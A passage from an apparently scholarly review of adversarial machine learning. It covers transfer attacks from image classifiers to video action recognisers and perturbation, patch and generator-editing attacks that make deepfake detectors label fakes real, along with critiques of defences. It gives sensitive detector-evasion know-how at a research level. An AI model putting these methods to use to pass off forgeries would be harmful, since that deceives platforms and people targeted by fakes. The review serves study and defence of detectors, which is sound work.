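The attacker can't start from δ = 0, where the cosine is already at its maximum and its gradient is zero. Wei and colleagues therefore start with a change of 0.01/255 to every value and take 60 steps with the Adam optimiser. They then reassemble the frames into a video. To attack several image classifiers at once, they add up the cosines.

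The table gives the percentage of clips misclassified. The four image classifiers are AlexNet, ResNet-101, SqueezeNet and VGG-16.

| Target | Kinetics-400, from ResNet-101 | Kinetics-400, from all four | UCF-101, from ResNet-101 | UCF-101, from all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL-50 | 64.5 | 72.3 | 60.4 | 76.2 |
| NL-101 | 56.3 | 65.0 | 71.3 | 71.3 |
| SlowFast-50 | 77.0 | 76.5 | 57.4 | 62.4 |
| SlowFast-101 | 74.8 | 79.8 | 50.5 | 56.4 |
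| TPN-50 | 90.3 | 88.0 | 71.3 | 75.2 |
| TPN-101 | 87.3 | 85.8 | 61.4 | 52.5 |
| Average | 75.0 | 77.9 | 62.0 | 65.7 |

The other three image classifiers averaged only 54% to 58% on Kinetics-400 when used alone. ResNet-101 may have an advantage because all six targets use a 3D version of a ResNet. Adding the other classifiers to it raised the average by less than three percentage points and slightly weakened the attack against three of the targets.

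The size of the change can't explain all of this success. Wei and colleagues also tried dispersion reduction, an older attack that makes a layer's activations more uniform. With the same image classifiers and the same limit on the size of the change, its success rate averaged only 28% to 41% on Kinetics-400.

Wang, Guo and Wang (2023), in *Global-Local Characteristic Excited Cross-Modal Attacks from Images to Videos*, reran the attack with all four classifiers and got a success rate of 78.8%, close to the original 77.9%. They also tested attacks from TPN-101, a strong video surrogate. The best of these succeeded on 82.6% of Kinetics-400 clips after a fine-tuning step, compared with 81.7% for the Image-to-Video attack from DenseNet-121, another image classifier. The comparison may favour the image surrogate, because the average for TPN-101 leaves out the TPN targets, which were the easiest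 to fool in the earlier tests.

### Evidence for shared features

Wei and colleagues attribute the transfer to image and video networks computing similar features. They compared middle-layer activations for 400 Kinetics-400 videos and found cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.38, depending on the networks and layers. Adversarial perturbations barely changed these similarities.

The cosines are weak evidence. The layers end in an operation that sets negative values to zero, so even unrelated activations would have a positive cosine. If the values before that operation were independent draws from a Gaussian with mean 0, the expected cosine would be 1/π, or about 0.32. Real activations may contain more zeros, which would lower that baseline. Separately trained networks can also store the same features in different orders, so a direct comparison would miss the match.

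Wei and colleagues also found that as the attack reduced the cosine similarity between clean and attacked activations in the image classifier, the similarity fell in the video network too. The correlation between the two curves was 0.92 to 0.99 for SlowFast-101 and TPN-101. Any two steadily falling curves correlate strongly, so the exact figures mean little, but the fall shows that the perturbation also disrupts the video network's features.

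### Adding time to an image surrogate

Naseer, Mahmood and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Using Dynamic Cues*, gave image transformers information about movement. A transformer represents each patch of an image as a token, which is a list of numbers. The team trained a small block that turns each video frame into one additional token. They fed these tokens into the image network along with the patches of one randomly chosen frame, and trained a new output layer to name the action. They kept the image network's own weights fixed.

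The attack raises the loss for the correct action and also pushes the network's summary of the picture, c, away from the original:

maximise L_action(x + δ, y) − cos(c(x + δ), c(x))

The table shows the target model's accuracy before and after an attack built on DINO, an image transformer trained without labels. The attack used momentum and random resizing, with a perturbation limit of 16/255. HMDB-51 is another dataset of human action videos, and Something-Something v2 shows people handling everyday objects.

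| Target | Dataset | Clean | Plain DINO | DINO with time tokens | Share of clean accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeSformer | Kinetics-400 | 75.6% | 51.8% | 35.8% | 47% |
| TimeSformer | UCF-101 | 90.6% | 64.9% | 45.2% | 50% |
| TimeSformer | HMDB-51 | 59.1% | 23.1% | 7.3% | 12% |
| TimeSformer | Something-Something v2 | 45.1% | 22.6% | 15.8% | 35% |
| 3D ResNet | Kinetics-400 | 60.5% | 27.6% | 18.3% | 30% |
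| 3D ResNet | UCF-101 | 79.9% | 43.5% | 32.2% | 40% |
| 3D ResNet | HMDB-51 | 45.4% | 16.7% | 10.6% | 23% |
| 3D ResNet | Something-Something v2 | 26.7% | 13.7% | 12.0% | 45% |

The time tokens made all of these attacks stronger, but movement may not be the only reason. The plain attack used only the cosine, while the version with time tokens also used the correct action labels and was trained on the target's training set.

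Naseer and colleagues conclude that divided space-time attention, which compares patches across frames and patches within a frame in separate steps, resists these attacks better than 3D convolution. TimeSformer, which uses divided attention, had higher accuracy after the attack than the 3D ResNet on three of the four datasets, but it also started out more accurate. TimeSformer kept a larger share of its clean accuracy on Kinetics-400 and UCF-101, and the 3D ResNet kept a larger share on the other two. With a single sign step from the same surrogate, TimeSformer kept the larger share on three of the four. The result depends on the attack and the dataset, and two networks are too few to show that the type of attention is responsible.

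A comparison of three surrogates shows that the features a surrogate has learned can matter more than how well it classifies video. DINO, DeiT-B and CLIP share an architecture, but DeiT-B learned from labelled images and CLIP from images with captions. With time tokens, attacks built on DINO reduced TimeSformer's accuracy on Kinetics-400 to 35.8%, compared with 40.6% for DeiT-B and 56.7% for CLIP. CLIP was the worst surrogate even though it was the best of the three at recognising actions. Its perturbations contained patterns that looked like text, which are of little use against a network that never learned from captions.

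These results are hard to compare with the Image-to-Video success rates, even though the budgets are equal. Wei and colleagues attacked 32-frame clips that every target had classified correctly, while Naseer and colleagues used eight frames and included videos that the target already misclassified. The drop from 75.6% to 35.8% means the attack made TimeSformer misclassify at least 53% of the videos it had classified correctly.

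### Breaking the link between frames

Wang, Guo and Wang changed the Image-to-Video attack in two ways. They blended pairs of frames and made the perturbation work on the blends, and they made the features of neighbouring attacked frames less similar. With VGG-16 as the surrogate on Kinetics-400, most of the improvement came from blending. The average success rate was 56.4% for the original attack, 66.0% with blending, 58.8% with the second change and about 70% with both. The second change alone slightly weakened the attack when SqueezeNet was the surrogate, but added six percentage points with ResNet-101 on UCF-101.

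Kim, Son and colleagues (2023), in *Breaking Temporal Consistency*, trained a universal perturbation for video using only still images and an image classifier. They added different frames of the perturbation to the same photograph, treated the results as a short video and made the features of neighbouring frames as different as possible. The attacker repeats the pattern until it covers the whole video, so the video's length and the starting point don't matter. They report better results than earlier methods on UCF-101 and Kinetics-400.

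More recent attacks use other kinds of targets and perturbations. *ReToMe-VA* (2024) uses an image-generating model to alter videos without a fixed limit on how much each pixel can change. It reports better transfer than temporal translation against both convolutional networks and transformers, but the lack of a limit makes the comparison uneven.

*Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Video-based MLLMs* (2025) uses a chat model that accepts images as a surrogate to attack chat models that accept video, including VideoChat and Video-LLaMA. The attack disrupts the features from the surrogate's vision model and from its projector, which converts the vision model's features into input for the language model. *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (2026) attacks models that describe driving scenes. It measures success by how much the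 description's meaning changes, so its results can't be compared with misclassification rates.

### Shared features or inherited weights?

Image and video networks may have similar features because they learned from similar pictures. Many video networks also start from weights trained on images. I3D, for example, turns an image classifier's 2D filters into 3D ones by repeating them across time. If such a network keeps much of what it learned from images, the image classifier used to make an attack is likely to share some features with the video network it targets.

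Inherited weights can help an attacker. The attack in *From Pretrain to Pain* uses a public pretrained model and requires no knowledge of the new task or its training data. When developers leave the public model's weights unchanged and train only a new output stage, the attacker has the exact weights of most of the target. Further training of those weights changes the target's gradients, so a perturbation made on the public model transfers less well.

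The Image-to-Video results suggest that an attack can transfer even when the video model hasn't inherited weights from an image model. Wei and colleagues say they trained their video networks from scratch on Kinetics-400. If that means they started from random weights, the 77.9% success rate must have another cause, such as similar training images or the ResNet design that the targets share with the best surrogate.

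Naseer and colleagues also describe their video models as trained from scratch, but they used TimeSformer's public code with its default settings, and developers usually start TimeSformer from image-trained weights. In one of their tests, the attacker had no access to the target's training data or labels. Perturbations made on DINO, adapted using Kinetics-400, reduced I3D's accuracy on UCF-101 from 79.7% to 13.2%, but left the 3D ResNet with 41.5% and TimeSformer with 63.2%. Inherited weights might explain I3D's large drop if this copy had started from an image classifier, but the team's description suggests that it didn't.

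None of these experiments isolates the effect of inheritance. A direct test would be to train the same video network twice, once from random weights and once from image-trained weights, and attack both with the same perturbed clips. On clips that both versions classify correctly, a higher success rate against the version with image-trained weights would measure how much inheritance contributes. MMAction2's *Model Zoo Summary* already lists both versions of a 50-layer TPN, with 74.20% accuracy on Kinetics-400 without ImageNet weights and 76.74% with them. PyTorchVideo's *Model Zoo and Benchmarks* also lists versions of I3D and SlowFast with no pretraining.

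## 2020 to 2026: detectors of synthetic still images under attack

A detector of synthetic still images is an image classifier with two possible labels, so most attacks on image classifiers work on it with few changes. The forger usually wants the detector to label a fake image "real".

In 2020, a 17-year-old student invented a congressional candidate, Andrew Walz, and got Twitter to verify the candidate's account. The profile picture came from StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is trained to make images against a second network that learns to distinguish them from real ones. Carlini and Farid (2020), in *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, ran the picture through a leading detector, which rated it 87% likely to be fake. After they added an invisible perturbation, the detector rated it 99% likely to be real.

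### Five attacks on one detector

The detector was a ResNet-50 that Sheng-Yu Wang and colleagues had trained on 720,000 images, half real and half made by ProGAN, a GAN. It also recognised fakes from ten other generators. Its AUC was 0.97 on the full test set and stayed above 0.94 after blurring and JPEG compression.

Carlini and Farid began with the smallest-change problem. With f(x) for the detector's "fake" score, the attack is:

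minimise ‖δ‖₂ + c·f(x + δ)

With the detector's threshold set so that it wrongly flagged 5% of real images, a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 0.02 hid half of the fakes, and one with a norm of 0.1 hid 99.9%. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 image, a norm of 0.02 changes each value by about 1/76 of the smallest step an image file can store, so saving the image rounded the perturbation away.

They therefore limited every change to one step, 1/255, and restored the pixels that helped the attack least, one by one, as in the Carlini and Wagner ℓ0 attack. The altered images could now survive saving. Changing 1% of the pixels hid half of the fakes, and changing 4% hid 89.7%. Getting half of the real images flagged as fake was harder and required changing almost 7% of the pixels. A similar attack on a second detector, built by Frank and colleagues, cut the share of ProGAN images it caught from 99%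 to 0%, but changed half of the pixels.

The second attack used a fixed budget. The other three were a patch, a change to the image generator's input, and a transfer attack. The table gives the first detector's AUC.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| One-step changes to 40% of pixels | 0.966 | 0.27 |
| One-step changes to every pixel | 0.966 | 0.0005 |
| Visible patch over 1% of the image | 0.966 | 0.085 |
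| Changed generator input | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| Transfer from a surrogate | 0.96 | 0.22 |

An AUC of 0.0005 means that a fake scored higher than a real image in only one pair out of 2,000.

Carlini and Farid's patch was a single 24-pixel-wide square of visible noise. They optimised it on 5,000 images and tested it on 10,000 others, so a forger could paste it onto any new fake without further computation.

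The fourth attack changed the inputs to the image generator, StyleGAN, instead of editing a finished picture. StyleGAN takes one list of numbers for high-level attributes, such as pose and hair, and another for low-level ones, such as freckles. The attack searched for a single low-level list that would make the detector classify the image as real whatever the high-level list was. The resulting faces looked as realistic as ordinary StyleGAN faces.

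The researchers trained a smaller network, a ResNet-18, as the surrogate for the transfer attack. Its AUC was 0.85, and its error rate was about three times the target's. One-step perturbations computed on the surrogate reduced its AUC to 0.003 and the target's to 0.22. Both networks were trained on ProGAN images, which probably helped the attack, so the result doesn't show how well the attack would work if the two networks' training data were unrelated.

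### Attacks on two face detectors

Gandhi and Jain (2020), in *Adversarial Perturbations Fool Deepfake Detectors*, tested two older attacks on two networks they had trained to recognise face swaps. They used 5,000 photographs of celebrities and 5,000 fakes. For the transfer attacks, they made the perturbations on one network and tested them on the other. Both networks were trained on the same data, so an attacker in this test knew a good deal about the target.

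The table shows the percentage of fakes that each detector still caught. The last row is the average for four versions of the ResNet-18 that the researchers trained with a defence.

| Detector | No attack | Fast gradient sign, white-box | Fast gradient sign, transfer | Carlini and Wagner, white-box | Carlini and Wagner, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 99.7 | 0.0 | 8.9 | 0.0 | 26.6 |
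| ResNet-18 | 95.4 | 7.5 | 20.8 | 0.0 | 4.6 |
| ResNet-18, defended | 93.9 | 12.5 | 31.5 | 0.5 | 14.3 |

The defence, Lipschitz regularisation, penalises steep input gradients during training:

training loss + (λ/CN)·Σᵢ ‖∇ₓZᵢ‖₂²

Zᵢ is the logit for class i, C is the number of classes, N is the number of values in the image, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With smaller slopes, a small perturbation should change the logits less. The white-box attacks accounted for the defence by using the defended network's own gradients, and under the Carlini and Wagner attack the network still missed almost every fake. A stronger penalty didn't reliably help. With the largest λ, the network caught fewer fakes under both fast-gradient-sign attacks than the undefended network did.

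The other defence tries to remove the perturbation before classification, using a technique called Deep Image Prior. It trains a new network to reproduce only the suspect image. The network tends to learn the natural parts of the image before the perturbation, so the defender stops training partway and classifies the unfinished copy.

Gandhi and Jain tested this defence on only 100 images, because each took about 30 minutes to process. Of 40 perturbed fakes that had fooled the classifier, the defence caught 38. The sample included only ten real images, and the defence got nine of them right at one threshold and seven at another. The attacks were designed to fool the classifier alone. An attacker who knew about the restoration step could try to approximate its gradient, as Athalye and colleagues did with PixelDefend, so catching 38 of 40 is little evidence of how the defence would perform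 against an adaptive attack.

### Why detectors may be more fragile than object classifiers

Carlini and Farid report that reducing an ImageNet classifier to chance performance took an ℓ2 change more than 16 times as large as the one needed for a synthetic-image detector with the same architecture and image size. Elsewhere in the paper, they give the ratio as roughly 10.

One possible reason is the number of classes. Liu and colleagues found that a chosen wrong label rarely transfers from a single surrogate to another ImageNet classifier, because the networks give different wrong labels. A detector has only one wrong label for a fake, so any transferred mistake is the one the forger wants. But this doesn't explain why such small changes are enough. An attacker who will accept any mistake on ImageNet has 999 possible wrong labels, which should make the nearest boundary closer than it is in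 a two-class detector. Neither 2020 paper tested the effect of the number of classes.

The cues that detectors use are a more plausible explanation for the small changes. A dog differs from a cat in shape, colour and texture, and altering all of these takes a large perturbation. A good fake looks like a photograph, so the detector has to rely on faint patterns that people don't notice. For example, many generators build a small image and enlarge it, which leaves regular correlations between neighbouring pixels. A small perturbation may be enough to cancel such patterns.

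The detector may also have learned to recognise JPEG compression as well as fakery, which could happen if the real and fake training images had different compression histories. Carlini and Farid averaged the perturbations for 2,000 StyleGAN images and found a regular pattern aligned with the 8 × 8 blocks that JPEG uses. They suspected that the pattern came from JPEG traces in the training data, but had not confirmed this.

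### Attacks on frequency patterns and image statistics

Some attacks target these faint cues directly. When an image is split into wave patterns, as in JPEG, the regular correlations left by enlargement show up as unusually strong waves at particular frequencies. An attack can adjust the mixture of waves to resemble a photograph's, and also change pixels to lower the detector's score.

FPBA, a 2024 attack by Diao and colleagues, combines the two approaches and randomly varies the image's frequencies while computing gradients. StatAttack, by Hou and colleagues, applies changes that resemble natural image degradation, optimized to bring the statistics of fake images closer to those of real ones. Because this target doesn't depend on one detector's decision boundary, the perturbation may transfer to other detectors that use the same statistics.

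Other methods rebuild the picture. Fatima, Khan and Behzad (2025), in *Attack-Aware Deepfake Detection under Counter-Forensic Manipulations*, review several, including one that adds noise to an image and has a diffusion model remove it. A diffusion model generates pictures by removing noise in stages, so it replaces some of the original fine detail, along with the traces a detector needs. Another method trains a network to alter fakes until a set of detectors classifies them as real, while keeping the visible change small.

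A general-purpose attack can be stronger than a specialised one. In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) compared FPBA, a specialised attack, with projected gradient descent, a general-purpose image attack, on five face-forgery detectors. When the surrogate and target had different designs, projected gradient descent made the target misclassify 89.8% of attacked images, compared with 59.9% for FPBA, even though two of the detectors relied on frequency cues.

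### A forger need not stay within a norm

Gilmer and colleagues classify attackers by what they are allowed to submit:

- a given input with a change that nobody can see
- a given input with any change that preserves its content
- any input that doesn't look suspicious
- any input with the required kind of content
- any input at all

They looked for a real system where an attacker would have to keep the change invisible, and found no convincing example. A change that is hard to notice often helps, but an attacker who can't manage one can make a larger change or start from a different input.

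The invented candidate belongs in the third group. Carlini and Farid point out that any realistic portrait would have met the student's needs, so the student could have kept uploading new faces until one got through, without gradients, a surrogate model or any knowledge of machine learning. If a detector catches 90% of fakes and each result is independent, the student would need an average of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 uploads. The chance of at least one success in ten uploads is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

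This works only if the attacker doesn't need a particular face. Someone who wants to harass a specific person with a fake picture must keep that person recognisable, so they belong to the second group. They can still crop, resize or recompress the image, and according to Carlini and Farid, such ordinary edits often lower the detection rate for fakes by more than ten percentage points.

Moving second also helps either side, since a defender can collect the forger's images and train on them, and a forger can study the finished detector. Carlini and Farid expect the forger to have the advantage over hours or days and the defender over months or years. Most people see a social media post soon after it appears, so a detector that catches up months later may be too late.

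### Changing what the picture shows

Abdullah, Cheruvu and colleagues (2024), in *An Analysis of Recent Advances in Deepfake Image Detection*, built an attack without a norm limit. It starts with a fake face and a text prompt, such as "a face with lipstick". The image generator StyleCLIP makes the requested edit, and the attacker adjusts the generator's weights until a surrogate detector labels the result "real". A second term in the loss preserves image quality. The attacker adds no noise pattern and never queries the target detector.

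The surrogates were built on foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad collections of images. The researchers tested eight detectors, all trained on unattacked images from the forger's generator. They measured the relative fall in recall, where recall is the share of fakes a detector catches. If a detector catches 98% before the attack and 49% after it, the fall is 50%. The table gives the results for the smallest and largest surrogates.

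| Detector | EfficientNet surrogate | CLIP-ResNet surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| DCT | 57.4% | 88.4% |
| DE-FAKE | 75.8% | 80.0% |
| MesoNet | 44.8% | 76.1% |
| Resynthesis | 44.6% | 74.0% |
| CNN-F | 40.1% | 70.9% |
| Gram-Net | 41.7% | 47.2% |
| Patch-Forensics | 28.4% | 41.0% |
| UnivCLIP | 4.6% | 12.5% |

CNN-F is the method Carlini and Farid attacked in 2020. DCT, which relies on frequency patterns, did worst against the largest surrogate, even though no surrogate explicitly used frequencies. Adjusting the generator had removed the visible peaks from the fakes' average spectrum. UnivCLIP, which adds a simple classifier to a foundation model, did best.

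Abdullah and colleagues then built a similar detector on a foundation model pretrained on two billion captioned images, five times as many as UnivCLIP's. The attacks lowered its recall by at most 0.41%, but they used the same three surrogates as before. A software conflict kept the team from building a surrogate on the new foundation model, so they didn't test the detector against a forger with an equally strong model.

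Abdullah and colleagues tested adversarial training against a forger who could adapt to some extent. They retrained three detectors on attacked images, then let the forger retrain the CLIP-ResNet surrogate on the same fakes and attack again. Retraining the detectors reduced the fall in recall from 47.2% to 3.4% for Gram-Net, from 12.5% to 1.1% for UnivCLIP and from 41.0% to 15.6% for Patch-Forensics. This is better evidence than a test with old images, but the forger changed only the surrogate's training. They warn that other adaptations might still work, and describe adversarial training as a temporary measure.

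### Adversarial training on a second dataset

Serrano and colleagues published a broader test of adversarial training in January 2026. They trained five detectors on frames from FaceForensics++, a standard collection of manipulated face videos, treating each frame as a still image. They then retrained each detector from scratch, with adversarial images as 20% of the training set. They had made these images in advance by attacking undefended detectors, whereas Mądry and colleagues' method makes new ones against the model's current weights throughout training.

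The table gives the percentage of attacked images that the detectors misclassified, averaged over three attacks. Celeb-DF is a second set of face videos, which none of the detectors was trained on. "Same design" means the attacker used an undefended copy of the target's architecture.

| Attacks used in training | FaceForensics++, same design | FaceForensics++, other design | Celeb-DF, same design | Celeb-DF, other design |
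|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7 | 68.7 | 53.0 | 55.8 |
| Projected gradient descent | 20.2 | 34.2 | 58.4 | 59.9 |
| All three, made on one design | 1.1 | 20.1 | 59.1 | 60.8 |
| All three, made on five designs | 5.2 | 6.2 | 57.3 | 57.0 |
| FPBA, made on five designs | 32.2 | 25.9 | 49.5 | 48.9 |

Against attacks, adversarial training helped a great deal on FaceForensics++ but hardly at all on Celeb-DF, where most versions did slightly worse than no defence. On clean images, the average AUC stayed between 0.94 and 0.96 on FaceForensics++ and rose from 0.80 to between 0.82 and 0.83 on Celeb-DF.

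The 1.1% is much less impressive than it looks. Serrano and colleagues call the same-design test white-box, but they made all the test images by attacking the undefended detectors, so no attack used a defended detector's gradients. They also tested with the same attacks they had used in training. When they left one attack out of training and tested with it, the detectors misclassified 30% to 36% of its images, even in the same-design test.

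The Celeb-DF results also need care because the rates count every misclassified image, including those the detector would have got wrong without an attack, and the detectors were already much less accurate on that dataset. The experiment doesn't establish Serrano and colleagues' conclusion that an attacker doesn't need access to the defender's data, because the surrogates and targets were all trained on FaceForensics++ and only the test images came from elsewhere.

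They chose a budget of 9/255 after judging by eye that the changes were imperceptible. In Redgrave and Czajka's study, people usually noticed changes of about that size.

### Defences built on ordinary edits and fourth-order statistics

Fatima and colleagues trained a detector on six kinds of edit that might hide a forgery, such as recompression, slight warping and replacing the image's grain. For each training image, they tried three edits and used the one that raised the detector's loss most. At test time, the detector averaged its scores over three slightly altered copies of each image. Its AUC was 1.00 on clean images and after every kind of edit.

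The test used the same six kinds of edit as the training, with 240 images for each. It included no gradient attacks, and so none that averaged over the detector's random copies. The perfect AUC shows that the detector can handle the kinds of edit it was trained on, but it is weak evidence that the detector would withstand a forger who tries something else.

In *On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors*, Shahjahan, Ben Hamza and colleagues (2026) looked for a statistic that Abdullah and colleagues' attack leaves unchanged, and chose kurtosis. Kurtosis measures how much extreme values dominate a set of numbers. It is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. The lists (−1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1) and (−2, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, but their kurtosis is 1 and 4 respectively. A generator that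 leaves a few unusually strong frequencies should raise the kurtosis, even if the attack has made the mean and variance look normal.

The June 2026 paper adds the mean, variance, skewness (asymmetry) and kurtosis of image frequencies to existing detectors. With these additions, attacks using the CLIP-ResNet surrogate reduced recall by 9.8% instead of 88.4% for DCT, and by 15.0% instead of 70.9% for CNN-F. Patch-Forensics improved much less, with a fall of 58.6% instead of 72.8%. The 72.8% comes from a rerun, because Shahjahan and colleagues couldn't reproduce the 41.0% in the 2024 paper. They also measured a fall of 40.5% for DE-FAKE, compared with 80.0% in the 2024 paper. These differences remain unexplained, so the earlier ranking of the detectors is uncertain.

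The team also tested seven detectors from 2024 and 2025 with their published weights. Six scored between 48.7% and 66.0% on a set of StyleCLIP images that the team treats as attacked, and the best, D³, scored 81.9%. The team's improved version of D³ scored 97.15%, but unlike the original, it was trained on clean images from the forger's generator. The original scored only 80.8% on clean StyleCLIP images, so most of its errors seem to come from the unfamiliar generator rather than the attack. The comparison can't show how much of the gain is due to the new statistics.

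Almost all of these tests used the fixed images from 2024, made before the defence existed. On Eddoubi and colleagues' RAID images, which contain conventional perturbations, the improved D³ had an average precision (a measure of how well it ranks fakes above real images) of 0.873, only slightly better than the original's 0.857. In one preliminary adaptive attack, Shahjahan and colleagues pushed the kurtosis of fakes towards that of real images. The improved DCT detector's recall fell by about 30%, compared with 10% to 28% against the three older attacks. Forgers can therefore manipulate the new statistic, and a stronger attack might reduce recall further.

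### Looking for the perturbation itself

*Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (Kim, Kim and Woo, 2026) describes an attack and a defence developed around an international contest. The team generated 1,002 fake faces and perturbed them to fool twelve detectors at once, combining projected gradient descent with momentum, random resizing and simulated JPEG compression. The images also fooled five other groups of detectors at least 89% of the time. In the contest, the images evaded the organisers' detectors 90% of the time but other teams' detectors only 57.6% of the time. The team thinks the organisers' detectors were more like the ones it had attacked.

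The perturbations often lost their effect when a detector cropped the face first. The team couldn't find a perturbation within its budget that fooled detectors on both the full image and the crop.

They then tried to recognise attacked images by how a detector responds to small changes to the image. Their first test compared eight detectors' scores before and after cropping. It separated attacked from clean images with an AUC of 0.98, but it also reacted to JPEG compression. It wrongly flagged 87% of the contest's test images with an estimated JPEG quality below 50.

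A second test checked for unusual activations inside a network. It had a perfect AUC in a trial with 100 images of each kind, but when the team applied it to the full contest data, it detected none of their 1,002 attacked images. Other defences with near-perfect results on a hundred or so images may also fail on larger sets.

The third test, which was more successful, applies a median filter, replacing each pixel with the middle value of the nine in its 3 × 3 neighbourhood, and measures how far the detector's logit moves. Filtering removes much of a fine perturbation, so the logit should move further for an attacked image. Kim and colleagues tried this with six detectors built on the same foundation model. The test worked best with EFFORT, where it separated attacked from clean images with an AUC of 0.98 on their own attacks and 0.81 to 0.89 on others. After JPEG compression at quality 80,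 the range fell to between 0.58 and 0.79, and at quality 70 or below the test was close to guessing.

None of the attacks in these experiments targeted the filter test. An attacker could include the filter in the gradient calculation and look for a perturbation that keeps EFFORT's logit low both before and after filtering. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an attack designed around EFFORT might evade both the detector and the test.

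## 2020 to 2026: deepfake video detectors, frame by frame and in sequence

A frame-level detector is an image classifier applied to a video one frame at a time, so an attacker can use an image attack on it unchanged. The attacker finds the face in each frame, perturbs the crop until the classifier labels it "real", and pastes it back. The detector resizes each crop before classifying it, but the attacker can backpropagate through this step because resizing is differentiable.

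Leading detectors worked frame by frame in 2020, when Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge compared entries on a hidden set of videos. According to Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021), in *Exposing Vulnerabilities of Deepfake Detection Systems with Robust Attacks*, the top two entries used only frame-level classifiers, and the third added a 3D convolutional network. The winner reported that nothing besides frame-by-frame detection had improved their score on the public leaderboard. Neekhara, Dolhansky and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Threats to DeepFake Detection*, suggest this was because generators had become better at keeping a face consistent over time, but single frames still showed traces of how they enlarge images.

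### Frame-by-frame attacks and compression

In *Adversarial Deepfakes*, Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2020) attacked two frame-level classifiers, XceptionNet and MesoNet. They used 70 fake test videos from each of four manipulation methods in FaceForensics++. Their white-box attack was the basic iterative method with Carlini and Wagner's logit loss and a budget of 16/255. They saved the attacked videos both uncompressed and as MJPEG, which compresses every frame as a separate JPEG image. A second version of each attack used expectation over transformation (blur, noise, shifts and resizing).

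The table gives the percentage of attacked frames that the detector labelled "real".

| Detector | Attack | Mean ℓ∞ change | Uncompressed | After MJPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XceptionNet | White-box | 0.004 | 99.85 | 58.46 |
| XceptionNet | White-box, with transformations | 0.013 | 99.91 | 98.23 |
| XceptionNet | Query | 0.045 | 94.73 | 63.69 |
| XceptionNet | Query, with transformations | 0.047 | 96.19 | 83.94 |
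| MesoNet | White-box | 0.007 | 98.15 | 92.72 |
| MesoNet | White-box, with transformations | 0.025 | 99.67 | 99.50 |
| MesoNet | Query | 0.063 | 85.92 | 78.18 |
| MesoNet | Query, with transformations | 0.053 | 86.43 | 78.33 |

A change of 0.004 is about one step on the 0-to-255 scale, which probably explains why JPEG undid many of the attacks on XceptionNet. After MJPEG, 95.10% of frames made with NeuralTextures still passed as real, compared with 43.11% of those made with the DeepFakes method. XceptionNet was also least accurate on NeuralTextures without an attack, so these fakes probably started closer to the decision boundary.

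The transformations raised the success rate after MJPEG compression from 58.46% to 98.23%, but they also made the perturbation about three times as large. When Hussain and colleagues compared the two attacks at the same mean change of 0.008, the rates were 74.69% without transformations and 84.96% with them, so much of the original gain probably came from the larger perturbation.

Most shared videos use codecs such as H.264, which predict each block of a frame from nearby blocks or from other frames and store only the difference, rounded to a multiple of a step size. This rounding can erase a perturbation that changes from frame to frame. Suppose an attack changes a point by +3 in one frame and by −3 in the next, and the frames are otherwise identical. The difference is −6. If the step size is 16, this rounds to 0 and the decoded second frame keeps the +3, which may work against the attack.

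The white-box attack with transformations mostly still worked after H.264 compression, although it computed each frame's perturbation separately and none of its transformations imitated a video codec. At the heavy compression that FaceForensics++ uses for its low-quality videos, XceptionNet still labelled 80.39% of attacked frames "real", and MesoNet 90.50%. But this was the strongest of the attacks, and the team did not report H.264 results for the others.

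### The cost of querying every frame

The query attack used natural evolution strategies to estimate gradients from the probabilities that the classifier returned for each face crop. It took an average of 985 queries per frame, so a ten-second clip at 30 frames a second would take about 295,500. With transformations, the average rose to 2,153 per frame, or about 646,000 for the clip.

At Clarifai's 2018 price, 295,500 queries would cost about $700, and at Google's 2019 rate limit they would take about two and three-quarter hours. Neither the cost nor the time would stop a determined attacker with one short clip to alter. Starting the attack on each frame from the previous frame's perturbation might reduce the number of queries, since neighbouring frames look alike.

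A bigger obstacle is that the attack needs a score for every frame. A service that accepts only whole videos and returns one verdict gives an attacker much less information. Neekhara and colleagues argue that a provider could easily block such attacks by limiting queries and withholding scores, so they studied transfer.

### Face crops and transfer between detectors

Differences in how deepfake detectors extract faces complicate the transfer of attacks between them, a problem that ordinary image classifiers don't share. Two detectors may use face finders that draw different boxes around the same face, then resize, crop and normalise the image differently. If neighbouring pixels carry changes of +8 and −8, a detector that uses the crop at full size receives the whole pattern, but one that halves the crop by averaging those pairs of pixels receives none of it because the changes cancel.

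Neekhara and colleagues tested four frame-level detectors from the challenge's top three teams. They altered 100 fake videos to pass as real and 100 real videos to be flagged as fake. They counted success by video, excluding videos the detector already got wrong. Every attack succeeded on all videos against the detector used to build it. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates against the other three.

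| Surrogate | Plain attack | With random transformations | Universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B7, Selim | 38.5% to 59.5% | 62.0% to 89.0% | 65.0% to 94.5% |
| EfficientNet-B7, NTech Lab | 49.5% to 94.0% | 72.0% to 99.0% | 75.0% to 94.5% |
| XceptionNet, Team WM | 12.0% to 13.0% | 33.5% to 49.0% | 20.0% to 77.5% |
| EfficientNet-B3, Team WM | 15.5% to 22.0% | 35.0% to 47.5% | 50.5% to 66.5% |

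The random transformations were shifts, resizing and noise, chosen to imitate the differences between detectors. They raised the average transfer rate from 38% to 61%. The average perturbation also grew, from 0.0077 to 0.0135. Without a comparison at equal perturbation size, it is unclear how much of the gain came from the larger perturbations.

Differences in face boxes don't seem to have been the main obstacle to transfer. The two EfficientNet-B7 detectors came from different teams and used different face finders, but plain attacks transferred between them 59.5% of the time in one direction and 94.0% in the other. Team WM's two detectors shared a face finder but had different networks, and plain attacks transferred between them only 12.0% and 22.0% of the time. Random transformations raised those two rates to 46.0% and 47.5%, so they helped even where the boxes should have matched. Cropping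 can matter more, though, as in Kim and colleagues' 2026 contest entry, where the perturbations often failed once a detector cropped the face.

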